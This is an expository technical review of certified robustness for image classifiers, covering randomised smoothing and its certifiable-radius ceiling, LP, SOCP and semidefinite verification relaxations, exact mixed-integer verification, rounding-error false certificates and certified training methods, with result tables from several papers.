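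## Theory: the largest radius that randomised smoothing can certify

Interval bounds and linear relaxations work through a network layer by layer, and on large networks they become too loose or too slow. Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box. It builds a new classifier from the network's predictions on many noisy copies of an input, and certifies that classifier instead. The method works for networks of any size, but the amount of noise and the number of copies determine the largest radius it can certify, so this limit can be calculated before a model is trained.

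### From noisy votes to a certified radius

The network being smoothed is the base classifier, $f$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input coordinate. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give under this noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

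Suppose $f$ gives the top class with probability $p_A$, and $p_A$ is above one half. Then $g$ gives the same answer everywhere within the $\ell_2$ radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If 84.1% of noisy copies get the top class, the radius is $\sigma$. It takes 97.7% for $2\sigma$ and 99.87% for $3\sigma$.

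The proof looks for the worst possible base classifier. An attacker who moves the input by $\delta$ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many votes can change. Among all base classifiers with the same $p_A$, the one that loses the most votes is linear, with its decision boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Its top class keeps a share of

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big),$$

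which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Any other base classifier does at least as well. Cohen's group also prove that the radius is the best possible for someone who knows only $p_A$, because for every longer perturbation there is a base classifier with the same $p_A$ whose smoothed answer changes.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it:

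1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Classify $N$ new copies, usually 100,000, and count how often that class comes up.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence limit $p_{\text{lower}}$, which exceeds the true probability with a chance of at most $\alpha$, usually 0.001.
4. If $p_{\text{lower}}$ is above one half, return the class and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{lower}})$. Otherwise abstain.

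The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier $g$, as *Position* (2025), a critical paper on certification, also notes. An attacker may still be able to fool the base classifier $f$ within the radius. Each certificate holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so at $\alpha=0.001$, a test set of 10,000 images could contain up to ten false certificates on average.

A working system can't evaluate $g$ exactly either. It takes a smaller vote and abstains if the result is close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to stay just inside the certified radius and still make the vote so close that the system often abstains.

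### The ceiling

The largest possible radius comes from a unanimous vote. If the true probability of the top class were $p$, all $N$ copies would agree with probability $p^N$. The lower confidence limit is the value of $p$ at which this equals $\alpha$, so

$$p_{\text{lower}} = \alpha^{1/N}, \qquad R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/N}\big).$$

With $\alpha=0.001$ and $N=10{,}000$ samples, $p_{\text{lower}}$ is 0.99931 and the largest certifiable radius is $3.20\sigma$, or 0.80 for $\sigma=0.25$. With 100,000 samples, the largest certifiable radius is $3.81\sigma$, or 0.95 for the same $\sigma$. Any model's certified accuracy is zero beyond this radius.

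| Samples | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.52 | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

More samples raise the ceiling very slowly. Certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ takes about 220,000 unanimous votes, and $5\sigma$ takes about 24 million. Accepting a higher failure rate hardly helps either. At $\sigma=0.25$ and 100,000 samples, raising $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.05 only moves the ceiling from 0.95 to 1.00.

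Cohen et al. illustrate the problem with a base classifier that gives the same answer to every input. No perturbation can change its prediction, yet with $\sigma=0.25$ and 100,000 samples its certified radius is only 0.95. This limit is why their curves of certified accuracy fall gradually as the radius grows and then drop suddenly to zero. Above the limit, a certified accuracy of zero is no evidence about the network, because every network gets the same result, whereas a zero from a linear relaxation is at least weak evidence.

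### Converting to the l-infinity norm

Most adversarial training uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, while Gaussian smoothing certifies an $\ell_2$ ball. To certify an $\ell_\infty$ radius, the $\ell_2$ ball must reach the corners of the $\ell_\infty$ cube, so its radius must be larger by a factor of the square root of the number of input values, about 55 for CIFAR-10. An $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255 therefore requires an $\ell_2$ radius of about 0.435, and 8/255 requires about 1.74.

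With $\sigma=0.25$, the smaller of these radii can be certified if $p_{\text{lower}}$ is at least 95.9%. Certifying the larger would take about four trillion samples, all assigned the same class. At $\sigma=0.5$, the ceiling of 1.91 is just high enough for 8/255, but the base classifier must misclassify no more than about one noisy copy in 4,000. At $\sigma=1.0$, 8/255 requires a $p_{\text{lower}}$ of only 95.9%, but the noise has a standard deviation equal to the full brightness range of a pixel, and few networks are that accurate on such images.

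No calculation from $p_A$ alone can certify a larger cube than this conversion does, even though the $\ell_2$ ball contains many points outside the cube. If a cube's corners lie farther than $R$ from the input, some base classifier with the same $p_A$ has a smoothed version that changes its answer at one of them. A given smoothed classifier may still be robust at 8/255, but showing this would take more information than the vote provides.

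The conversion reduces the radius more for larger images. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has 150,528 values, so the factor is 388 instead of 55. With $\sigma=1.0$ and 100,000 samples, the largest $\ell_\infty$ radius that smoothing can certify is about 2.5/255.

Randomised smoothing can do well at small radii even after its certificate is converted from $\ell_2$ to $\ell_\infty$. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 test images at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255. They compared this with 50.0% for the IBP-trained network of Gowal and colleagues, whose certificates hold with certainty rather than with high probability.

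### How training choices move accuracy between radii

The base classifier has to recognise images under heavy noise, so Cohen's group train it on noisy images. Salman and colleagues add an attack and call their method SmoothAdv. For each training image, they search for a change of $\ell_2$ norm at most $\epsilon$ that lowers the average probability of the correct class over noisy copies. They then train on noisy copies of the altered image. The attack therefore targets the smoothed classifier. Ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the base classifier, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy after smoothing.

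The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, as percentages, for a two-step attack. They used the same $\sigma$ for training and certification, with 100,000 samples.

| σ | Attack radius in training | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 77 | 51 | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 64 | 53 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 64 | 46 | 38 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
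| 0.5 | 2.0 | 47 | 41 | 39 | 35 | 23 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 48 | 36 | 30 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 39 | 34 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 18 |

Raising either the attack radius or $\sigma$ lowers accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones. At $\sigma=0.25$, raising the attack radius from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 13 points and raises accuracy at radius 0.75 by 6 points. Raising $\sigma$ lowers accuracy at small radii more, but it also increases the largest radius that can be certified, which raising the attack radius does not.

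The model in the second row was trained with an attack radius of 1.0, but its certified accuracy falls from 45% at radius 0.75 to zero at 1.0. Any network would have zero certified accuracy there, because the ceiling is 0.95. With a million samples the ceiling would be 1.09, and the same network might then be certifiable at 1.0 on some images, but only where it classifies at least 99.997% of noisy copies correctly.

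### Smoothing an adversarially trained network

It is difficult to certify an adversarially trained network by smoothing it without retraining, mainly because the noise is far larger than the attacks. At $\sigma=0.5$, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image typically has an $\ell_2$ length of about 28, while an $\ell_\infty$ attack at 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of at most 1.74.

Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, measured the effect of noise on a CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks at 8/255. The network classified 82.1% of clean images correctly, 40.2% with noise of $\sigma=0.25$ and 16.1% with $\sigma=0.5$, where guessing would give 10%. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) likewise reports a sharp loss of certified accuracy when the base classifier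 was trained only on clean images.

Much of the loss is easy to repair. The network's batch normalisation layers rescale internal values using averages collected during training, and these averages are wrong for noisy images. Nandy's group recomputed them on noisy images without changing the trained weights, and accuracy at $\sigma=0.5$ rose from 16.1% to 62.4%.

After smoothing at $\sigma=0.5$, the adapted network had a certified accuracy of 22.7% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.0 and 2.9% at 1.75. An $\ell_2$ radius of 1.75 is just enough to cover the $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 used in training, so only about 3% of test images had a certificate at the training radius. Another network, trained against $\ell_2$ attacks of size 3.0, had a certified accuracy of 23.7% at 1.75. Its certified accuracy was zero at 2.0 and above, including at its training radius, because here too no network could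 be certified above the ceiling of 1.91.

Nandy and colleagues propose using the original network for predictions and the smoothed, adapted one only for certificates, so that accuracy and resistance to attack stay the same. This undermines the guarantee, because the smoothed classifier keeps its answer within the certified radius, but the user receives the original network's answer, which may change.

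They also report much higher certified accuracy when they choose $\sigma$ for each image. The theorem assumes the same $\sigma$ for the original and altered inputs, but an attacker's change could lead the selection rule to pick a different one. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the certificate still holds when $\sigma$ varies between inputs, as long as it is constant throughout each certified region. Its method performs well at both small and large radii, which is not possible with a single $\sigma$. Nandy's selection rule does not check that $\sigma$ is constant in each region, so the figures for a fixed $\sigma$ are safer to use.

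### Reducing the number of samples

Cohen's group needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying the full set of 50,000 images at that rate would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

One response is to accept smaller radii. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, estimate that $N$ samples preserve, on average, a share of about

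$$1 - 1.64\,\frac{z_\alpha}{\sqrt N}$$

of the radius that unlimited samples would give, provided the base classifier is right on most noisy copies of nearly every input. For $\alpha=0.001$, $z_\alpha$ is about 3.29, so 100 samples preserve 46% and 10,000 preserve 95%. They tested this on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images, by adding noise to the image and having a second model judge whether each answer was harmful. With 100 samples the average radius was about half of what 10,000 samples gave, and certification took 2.8 seconds.

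Using fewer samples works well for a defender who only needs small radii, but it may be useless for one who needs a particular radius. At $\sigma=0.5$, cutting the samples from 10,000 to 100 lowers the largest certifiable radius from 1.60 to 0.75, so radii between those two values can no longer be certified.

Instead of taking the vote, Park and colleagues use a second network to predict its result from the clean image. They compare the network's predictions with real votes on a separate set of images and subtract a safety margin large enough to cover most of the errors. One pass through this network replaces up to 10,000 noisy evaluations, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of that obtained by sampling. After about 100,000 inputs, the method has saved more computation than its preparation used.

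Park's method gives a weaker guarantee than ordinary smoothing. With ordinary smoothing, the failure rate of $\alpha$ holds for each input separately, because the only randomness is in the noise. In Park's method it holds only on average over inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration images. An attacker can choose inputs from outside that distribution, where false certificates could be more common.

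### Getting a larger radius from the same noise

Cohen's procedure lumps all the other classes together, so it abstains whenever the top class has less than half the vote. Their theorem also has a version that uses the probability $p_B$ of the runner-up:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

If the top class has 40% of the vote and the runner-up 10%, the formula that uses both probabilities gives a radius of about $0.51\sigma$, where the simpler formula gives none. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the gain is greatest at high noise levels, where votes are more spread out, but that the confidence limits need care because the two probabilities depend on each other. The largest certifiable radius does not change, because after a unanimous vote the upper limit on any other class's probability is at best $1-\alpha^{1/N}$, and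 the two formulas then give the same radius.

Certifying a larger radius than Cohen's for the same $p_A$ requires more information about the base classifier. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, use the gradient of the smoothed output, which measures how steeply the output changes around the input. This gave considerably larger certified radii than earlier methods on a task of predicting the angle of a rotated digit. Their theorems cover models that output a number, so they do not increase the largest certifiable radius for classifiers.

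## Experiments on fixed networks: changing only the verifier

If two sound verifiers certify different shares of the same images on the same network at the same radius, the difference must come from the verifiers. Most such comparisons use small networks, and some of the differences exceed 85 percentage points.

### One network, three relaxations

Maleki and colleagues compared three relaxations on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 units, at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1. Linear programming (LP) encloses each ReLU between straight lines. Semidefinite programming (SDP) also tracks the products of all pairs of units. Second-order cone programming (SOCP), the method they propose, tracks these products for only a few selected pairs.

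| Method | Accuracy at radius 0.1 | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| LP (certified) | 12.31% | – |
| SOCP (certified) | 52.31% | 0.31 |
| SDP (certified) | 86.15% | 328.98 |
| PGD attack (upper limit) | 90.00% | – |

The LP result alone places the network's true robust accuracy between 12% and 90%, while the SDP result narrows the range to between 86% and 90%. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 130 images. Running SDP on that many images would take about a month on the six-core processor used for the timings, at five and a half hours per image.

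The order of the three methods follows from their construction. If they start from the same limits on each unit and the same linear constraints, SOCP allows every solution that SDP allows, and LP allows every solution that SOCP allows, so LP can never give a tighter bound than the other two. The size of the gaps depends on the network. This one was trained with a penalty derived from a semidefinite bound, which probably favours SDP.

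At a radius of 0.12, LP certified no images, while SOCP certified 13.85%. On a second network, with two hidden layers and ordinary training, the share certified by LP fell to zero at 0.04, while SOCP certified 60.00% of images at 0.10. The 60.00% figure is surprisingly high for a network without robust training, and it would be useful to check it by attacking the same network at 0.10.

Much of SDP's running time is avoidable. Maleki and colleagues also ran the methods in sequence for each wrong class, starting with LP and moving to a slower method only if the faster one failed. They stopped working on an image as soon as SDP failed on any class, because the image could then not be certified. The fastest version certified the same 86.15% in 45 minutes per image instead of 329.

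### How a semidefinite bound works

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, introduced the relaxation that Maleki's group used. It starts from an exact description of a ReLU with input $s$ and output $z$:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge s, \qquad z(z-s)=0.$$

The equation forces $z$ to be either 0 or $s$, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. The product in the equation makes the problem non-convex, so the relaxation replaces every number with a vector and every product with a dot product. Each quantity's value becomes its vector's component along a fixed unit vector $e$. If all the vectors had to point along $e$, this would be the original problem, but the relaxation lets them point in other directions.

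The small network from the theory section, with margin $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, shows what this gains. Around the origin, its true robust radius is 0.5, and linear relaxation certifies it to 0.333. Write $s_1=x_1+x_2$ and $s_2=x_1-x_2$, now as vectors, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the two ReLU outputs. The semidefinite bound follows in four steps:

1. The limits on the input become $\|x_1\|\le\epsilon$ and $\|x_2\|\le\epsilon$.
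2. The equation for each ReLU makes $z_j$ perpendicular to $z_j-s_j$. This puts $z_j$ on a sphere that has $s_j$ as a diameter, so its component along $e$ is at most $\tfrac12(e\cdot s_j+\|s_j\|)$.
3. Adding the two ReLUs gives at most $e\cdot x_1+\tfrac12(\|s_1\|+\|s_2\|)$.
4. Since $\|s_1\|^2+\|s_2\|^2=2\|x_1\|^2+2\|x_2\|^2\le4\epsilon^2$, the two lengths add up to at most $2\sqrt2\,\epsilon$.

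The sum of the ReLUs is therefore at most $(1+\sqrt2)\,\epsilon$, or about $2.41\epsilon$, compared with $3\epsilon$ for the linear relaxation. This certifies the input to a radius of 0.414. At 0.4, linear relaxation fails unless the verifier splits the problem into three parts, but the semidefinite proof succeeds without splitting. The gain comes from the fourth step, which uses the fact that $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ cannot both have length $2\epsilon$. Methods that bound each ReLU separately lose this fact. The certified radius still falls short of 0.5 because the relaxation lets $x_1$ and $x_2$ be perpendicular, which is impossible for ordinary numbers.

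All these dot products form a matrix with a row for each input value, each hidden unit and the constant 1. For Maleki's network, the matrix has 1,285 rows and about 1.65 million entries. The solver must keep it positive semidefinite, which means that some set of vectors has exactly these dot products. SOCP keeps the linear constraints and adds at most 32 products per hidden layer, chosen separately for each image and wrong class. For each product, it enforces only $w^2\le ab$, where $w$ stands for the product and $a$ and $b$ for the squares of its two factors.

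### The convex relaxation barrier

While some researchers developed semidefinite bounds, others refined linear relaxations. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked how much more this refinement could achieve. They showed that most linear methods of the time, though they looked different, relaxed each activation function separately. For ReLUs, no such method can do better than using the triangle relaxation throughout and solving the resulting linear program exactly. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier, and it also applies to methods that work with the dual problem.

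Existing verifiers used shortcuts, so their bounds might have been much looser than the barrier required. To find out, Salman and colleagues computed the optimum, solving separate linear programs for the upper and lower bounds of each hidden unit. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives their results as percentages for a normally trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The exact search was limited to one hour per problem.

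| Radius | Fast linear method | Best separate relaxation | Exact search | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 64.9 | 73.6 | 86.5 | 89.9 |
| 0.03 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 79.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 6.0 | 46.6 |

Solving the relaxation exactly adds about ten percentage points at most, far too little to close the gap. At a radius of 0.05, the exact search certifies 6.0% of the images and PGD attacks succeed on 53.4%, so about 41% remain undecided.

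*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) later certified the same network at radius 0.05 on 28.0% of a sample of 500 images. A semidefinite relaxation can cross the barrier because it bounds ReLUs jointly. Branch and bound can also cross it, as can relaxing a ReLU together with the affine function that feeds it.

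Salman's group also measured the gap in radii on ten MNIST images. For both normally and adversarially trained networks, the smallest adversarial perturbation PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radius. For networks trained with linear bounds, the factor was below 1.5. Some of each gap may exist because PGD can miss smaller adversarial perturbations.

### Measuring the true radius

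An exact verifier can separate the two causes. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave each unstable ReLU a binary variable for whether it is off or on. A general-purpose solver then searches the combinations, discarding most of them in large groups. On 100 MNIST images and small networks, the best certified $\ell_\infty$ radius from incomplete methods was less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. A network robust at 0.1 would have certificates only up to about 0.05, so the incomplete verifiers caused most of the gap on these networks.

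For one adversarially trained MNIST network with 400 ReLUs, the verifier determined whether each test image was robust at radius 0.1. The network's exact robust accuracy is 90.26%. PGD had given an upper bound of 90.97%, and the best earlier certificates had given a lower bound of 84.59%. On an adversarially trained convolutional network, the verifier certified 92.79% of images and left 3.00% undecided. It took an average of 136 seconds per image, compared with 3.5 seconds for a network of the same design trained with linear bounds. The adversarially trained network had an average of 546 possibly unstable ReLUs out of 4,804, while the other had 121.

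The attack side of the bracket can also be loose, especially at large radii. On a network trained and tested at 0.1, PGD found errors on 4.11% of images and the exact verifier found them on 4.38%. On a network of the same design trained and tested at 0.4, the figures were 39.22% and 48.98%. A wide gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under PGD at a large radius may therefore include many vulnerable images on which PGD found no error.

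### Networks trained without a verifier in mind

Adversarial training does not account for any bounding method, so adversarially trained networks are a hard test for verifiers. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, tested one with an earlier and looser semidefinite bound, which bounds how steeply the margin can change anywhere in the ball and works only for networks with one hidden layer. Their adversarially trained MNIST network had 11% error under PGD at radius 0.1 but a far higher certified error.

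They also tested one network trained with this semidefinite bound and one trained with a linear bound, each with both verifiers. Converted from errors to accuracies at radius 0.1, the results were:

| Bound used in training | Accuracy under PGD | Certified by SDP | Certified by LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDP | 85% | 65% | 1% |
| LP | 78% | 7% | 74% |

Each verifier is nearly useless on the network trained for the other, although both networks resist attacks fairly well. Testing only one of these networks would therefore make the verifier it was trained for look much better. The size of the LP–SDP gap in Maleki's experiment may partly reflect the same effect, because that network's training also involved a semidefinite bound.

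The later relaxation is less sensitive to training, but Dathathri and colleagues estimate that standard solvers for it need about 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 hidden units. They rewrote the dual problem so that memory grows only in proportion to the number of units, and each step takes about as much computation as a few passes through the network. They then verified networks that had been trained without any bounds. The table shows some of their results as percentages of 500 test images.

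| Network | Radius | LP | SDP | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.1 | 26.6 | 91.0 | 93.4 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.1 | 0.4 | 87.8 | 95.2 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller convolutional | 2/255 | 5.8 | 39.6 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional | 2/255 | 2.2 | 32.8 | 64.0 |

On the MNIST convolutional network, a linear verifier certifies almost nothing, yet at least 87.8% of the images are robust. Proving this takes up to three hours per image on a graphics processor. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy is still 31 points below accuracy under PGD, compared with 13 points on the smaller one. Preliminary experiments suggested that the gap keeps growing with network size. The data do not show how much of the gap is real vulnerability, but Dathathri and colleagues attribute its growth to looser bounds.

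A similar effect appeared on a network that generates images of digits, where the verifier had to prove that a small change to the network's input keeps the output close to a given image. Interval bounds proved this for half the test cases at a radius of about 0.01, and the semidefinite method proved it for half at about 0.5.

### When a complete verifier runs out of time or memory

A complete verifier with a time limit can fail to certify images that a relaxation certifies. Tjeng and colleagues ran their exact search on the network that Raghunathan's group had trained with their first semidefinite bound. The search reached its 20-minute limit on 372 images that the semidefinite bound had already certified, so counting time-outs as uncertified leaves out images already proven robust.

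Several papers appear to have tested this network at a radius of 0.1. The best separate relaxation of each ReLU certifies 39.9% of images, the first semidefinite bound 65.2%, the exact search 69.2%, and Dathathri's method, the newest, 85.2% on its sample of 500. Accuracy under PGD on those 500 images was 86.4%, so Dathathri's method left only 1.2% of them undecided. Salman and colleagues list the network as adversarially trained, but its clean error, PGD error and both bounds from the exact search match Tjeng's figures for the SDP-trained network to two decimal places.

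Even verifiers of the same kind can produce different results. The fast linear method in Salman's experiments certified 32.5% of images on this network, while Raghunathan's table lists 1% for a linear bound from the same line of work. One possible reason is that the two methods handle impossible pixel values differently. Most pixels in an MNIST image are completely black, so an attacker can only make them brighter. If a verifier also allows values darker than black, those pixels vary over a range twice as wide as necessary.

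Branch and bound has since become much faster, but its search still needs limits. Maleki and colleagues compared SOCP with $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines linear bounds with splitting, on networks from certified training. They limited $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN to 120 seconds per property and 10,000 parts. Wherever both methods finished, their certified accuracies were within three points of each other, and SOCP was usually slightly ahead. SOCP led because of these limits, since without them $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN would eventually have settled the remaining images.

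Branch and bound can also run out of memory, because it stores every subproblem it has not yet resolved. On two MNIST networks that Maleki's group verified beyond their training radius, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN ran out of memory even with smaller batches. The group recorded these results as unavailable rather than zero. SOCP certified some images on both networks.

SDP-CROWN, a 2025 method, is designed to avoid the trade-off between speed and tightness. It uses fast linear bound propagation with an added constraint on the combined $\ell_2$ length of several units, and it doesn't build the large semidefinite matrix.

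### Rounding errors and false certificates

Time-outs and loose bounds make certified accuracy too low, but rounding errors can make it too high. The proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, whereas computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, for example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. The order of additions therefore affects the result, and that order can differ from one machine to another.

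*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes an error in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues, which computes a Lipschitz constant to bound how fast the margin can change as the input changes. For a toy network with extremely small weights, rounding made this constant exactly zero, which would mean that no change to the input could affect the answer, but the answer flips whenever the input changes sign. The new certifier, whose code comes with a proof of correctness, computes a small positive constant and does not certify the input at which the two classes tie.

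The problem is not limited to one program. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that ignoring rounding can produce false certificates. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proved that a correct certificate for the idealised network need not hold for the deployed one. A natural remedy is to verify the code that runs, including its rounding. But general software verifiers do not scale well to large networks, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), so users return to idealised models.

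Relaxations that need a numerical solver also risk giving an invalid bound. The verifier must compute an upper bound on the wrong class's lead, and a solver that stops before it reaches the maximum may return a value that is too low. Dathathri and colleagues avoid this by working with the dual problem, where any permitted values of the variables give a valid bound, even if they are far from optimal. During the search they use a quick approximation that takes 0.2 seconds per step. For the final certificate they use a more exact calculation, which takes about five minutes on a large convolutional network.

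Rounding is unlikely to explain the large differences between verifiers, since it would have to change the sign of the bound on most of the images. Certified accuracy also never exceeds accuracy under PGD in these comparisons, as expected if the certificates are correct. This is only a weak check, because PGD can miss an attack that exists, and a false certificate for that image would then go undetected.

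### Reading a certified accuracy of zero

A loose verifier can fail to certify any images even at a very small radius. Maleki and colleagues verified a small convolutional MNIST network at radius 0.010, a tenth of the radius in their main experiment. LP certified none of the images, but SOCP certified 86.67%, so the network was robust on most of them and the zero was due to the linear verifier. On a similar CIFAR-10 network at radius 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, LP certified 2.00% and SOCP 41.02%.

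A better verifier can prove that a network is robust on some images that a weaker one failed to certify, but its failure to certify the rest does not show that the network is vulnerable there. In the table from Salman's group, certified accuracy at radius 0.05 was low both because the network was vulnerable and because the original verifier was too weak. PGD found adversarial examples for more than half the images, and the semidefinite method later certified more than a quarter of the images.

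The implications for larger radii are less clear. Salman, Tjeng and Dathathri's groups tested adversarially trained MNIST networks only at radii of 0.1 or below. The PGD-trained network in CTBENCH had a certified accuracy of about zero at 0.3, where many more ReLUs are likely to be unstable. The verifier's limits may well explain that result too, but none of these comparisons tested a better verifier on such a network at that radius.

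## Experiments on training: learning from attacks or from bounds

A defender can also keep the verifier fixed and change how the network learns. With the same architecture and radius, a different training method can raise certified accuracy from close to zero to about 94% on MNIST at radius 0.3, and from about 1% to about 64% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. This usually lowers ordinary accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 the drop is much larger at 8/255 than at 2/255.

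### What an attack leaves out of the loss

Adversarial training computes the loss for each image at a single point, the altered image $x_{\text{adv}}$ that the attack finds:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = L\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}), y\big).$$

A verifier's bound depends on the range of values each unit could take over the ball. The adversarial training loss does not include these ranges, so minimizing it does not directly narrow them or keep ReLUs stable. The two networks in Baader's example compute the same function but have different IBP bounds. Their adversarial loss is the same on every input, so adversarial training does not favor the one that is easier to certify.

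Jovanović and colleagues trained a convolutional MNIST network with 100 steps of PGD at radius 0.3. It classified 98.2% of clean test images correctly, and 91.0% under PGD at 0.3. The best of the five relaxations they tried, CROWN, certified only 11.9% of the images at that radius. A network that gives every image the same label can do almost as well, because the most common digit makes up about 11.3% of the test set. Certified accuracy was also 11.3% in some of their other experiments, when training collapsed.

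The same network is much easier to certify at smaller radii. Its average certified radius with CROWN, computed as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, is about 0.23. Certified accuracy cannot exceed 98.2% at any radius or 11.9% beyond 0.3, so CROWN must certify at least 45% of the images at radius 0.15 to reach that average. For a normally trained network of the same design, the average was about 0.03, counting radii up to 0.07. Adversarial training therefore made the network easier to certify, but most certified radii were smaller than the training radius.

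Unstable ReLUs are a likely reason. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, counted them in three CIFAR-10 networks at radius 2/255. Their method, SABR, combines attacks with interval bounds. The table gives the average percentage of ReLUs in each state over the whole ball.

| Training | Always on | Always off | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 15.2 | 19.3 | 65.5 |
| SABR | 34.3 | 62.0 | 3.67 |
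| IBP | 25.6 | 73.2 | 1.18 |

These counts use interval bounds, so they include ReLUs that a tighter method could show to be stable. The true difference is probably smaller than a factor of 55.

Training with stronger attacks indirectly tightens the bounds. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) found in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that CIFAR-10 networks had a lower loss under interval bounds when adversarial training used more attack steps. They suggest that these networks are closer to linear around each image. The effect is evidently too weak to produce certificates at the full training radius.

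### Training on interval bounds

Certified training computes the loss from a verifier's bounds instead of from an attack. With IBP, each training step works as follows:

1. Pass the whole ball around the image through the network as intervals.
2. For each wrong class $i$, find the centre $m_i$ and the half-width $r_i$ of the interval for its lead over the correct class.
3. Compute the loss as if every wrong class reached its upper limit at once:

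$$L_{\text{IBP}} = \ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y} e^{m_i+r_i}\Big).$$

4. Adjust the weights to reduce this loss.

The IBP loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, and the adversarial loss is a lower bound. The IBP loss also contains the half-widths of the intervals, so training on it narrows them directly. In the networks that Müller and colleagues examined, the first layer multiplied interval widths by an average of 4.56 after PGD training and 0.64 after IBP training.

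Small weights and inactive units keep intervals narrow, but they also restrict what the network can compute. On individual images, 26% of the ReLUs in the IBP-trained network were active, compared with 37% in the PGD-trained one. Müller's group describe IBP training as over-regularised because it constrains the network more than robustness requires, which lowers its accuracy.

### Why looser bounds can train better

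Tighter relaxations certify more images on a fixed network. Jovanović and colleagues tested whether they also work better in training. They trained the same convolutional MNIST network with five relaxations at radius 0.3 and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. The relaxations were IBP, CROWN, DeepZ (equivalent to the parallel-line method of Weng's group) and two hybrids, hBox and CROWN-IBP. hBox uses intervals for unstable ReLUs and exact expressions for stable ones, and CROWN-IBP uses intervals inside the network and CROWN for the output.

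The middle column shows how tight each relaxation is, measured by its average certified radius on a normally trained network.

| Relaxation | Average certified radius | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.007 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 0.018 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.022 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 0.030 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 0.034 | 70.2% |

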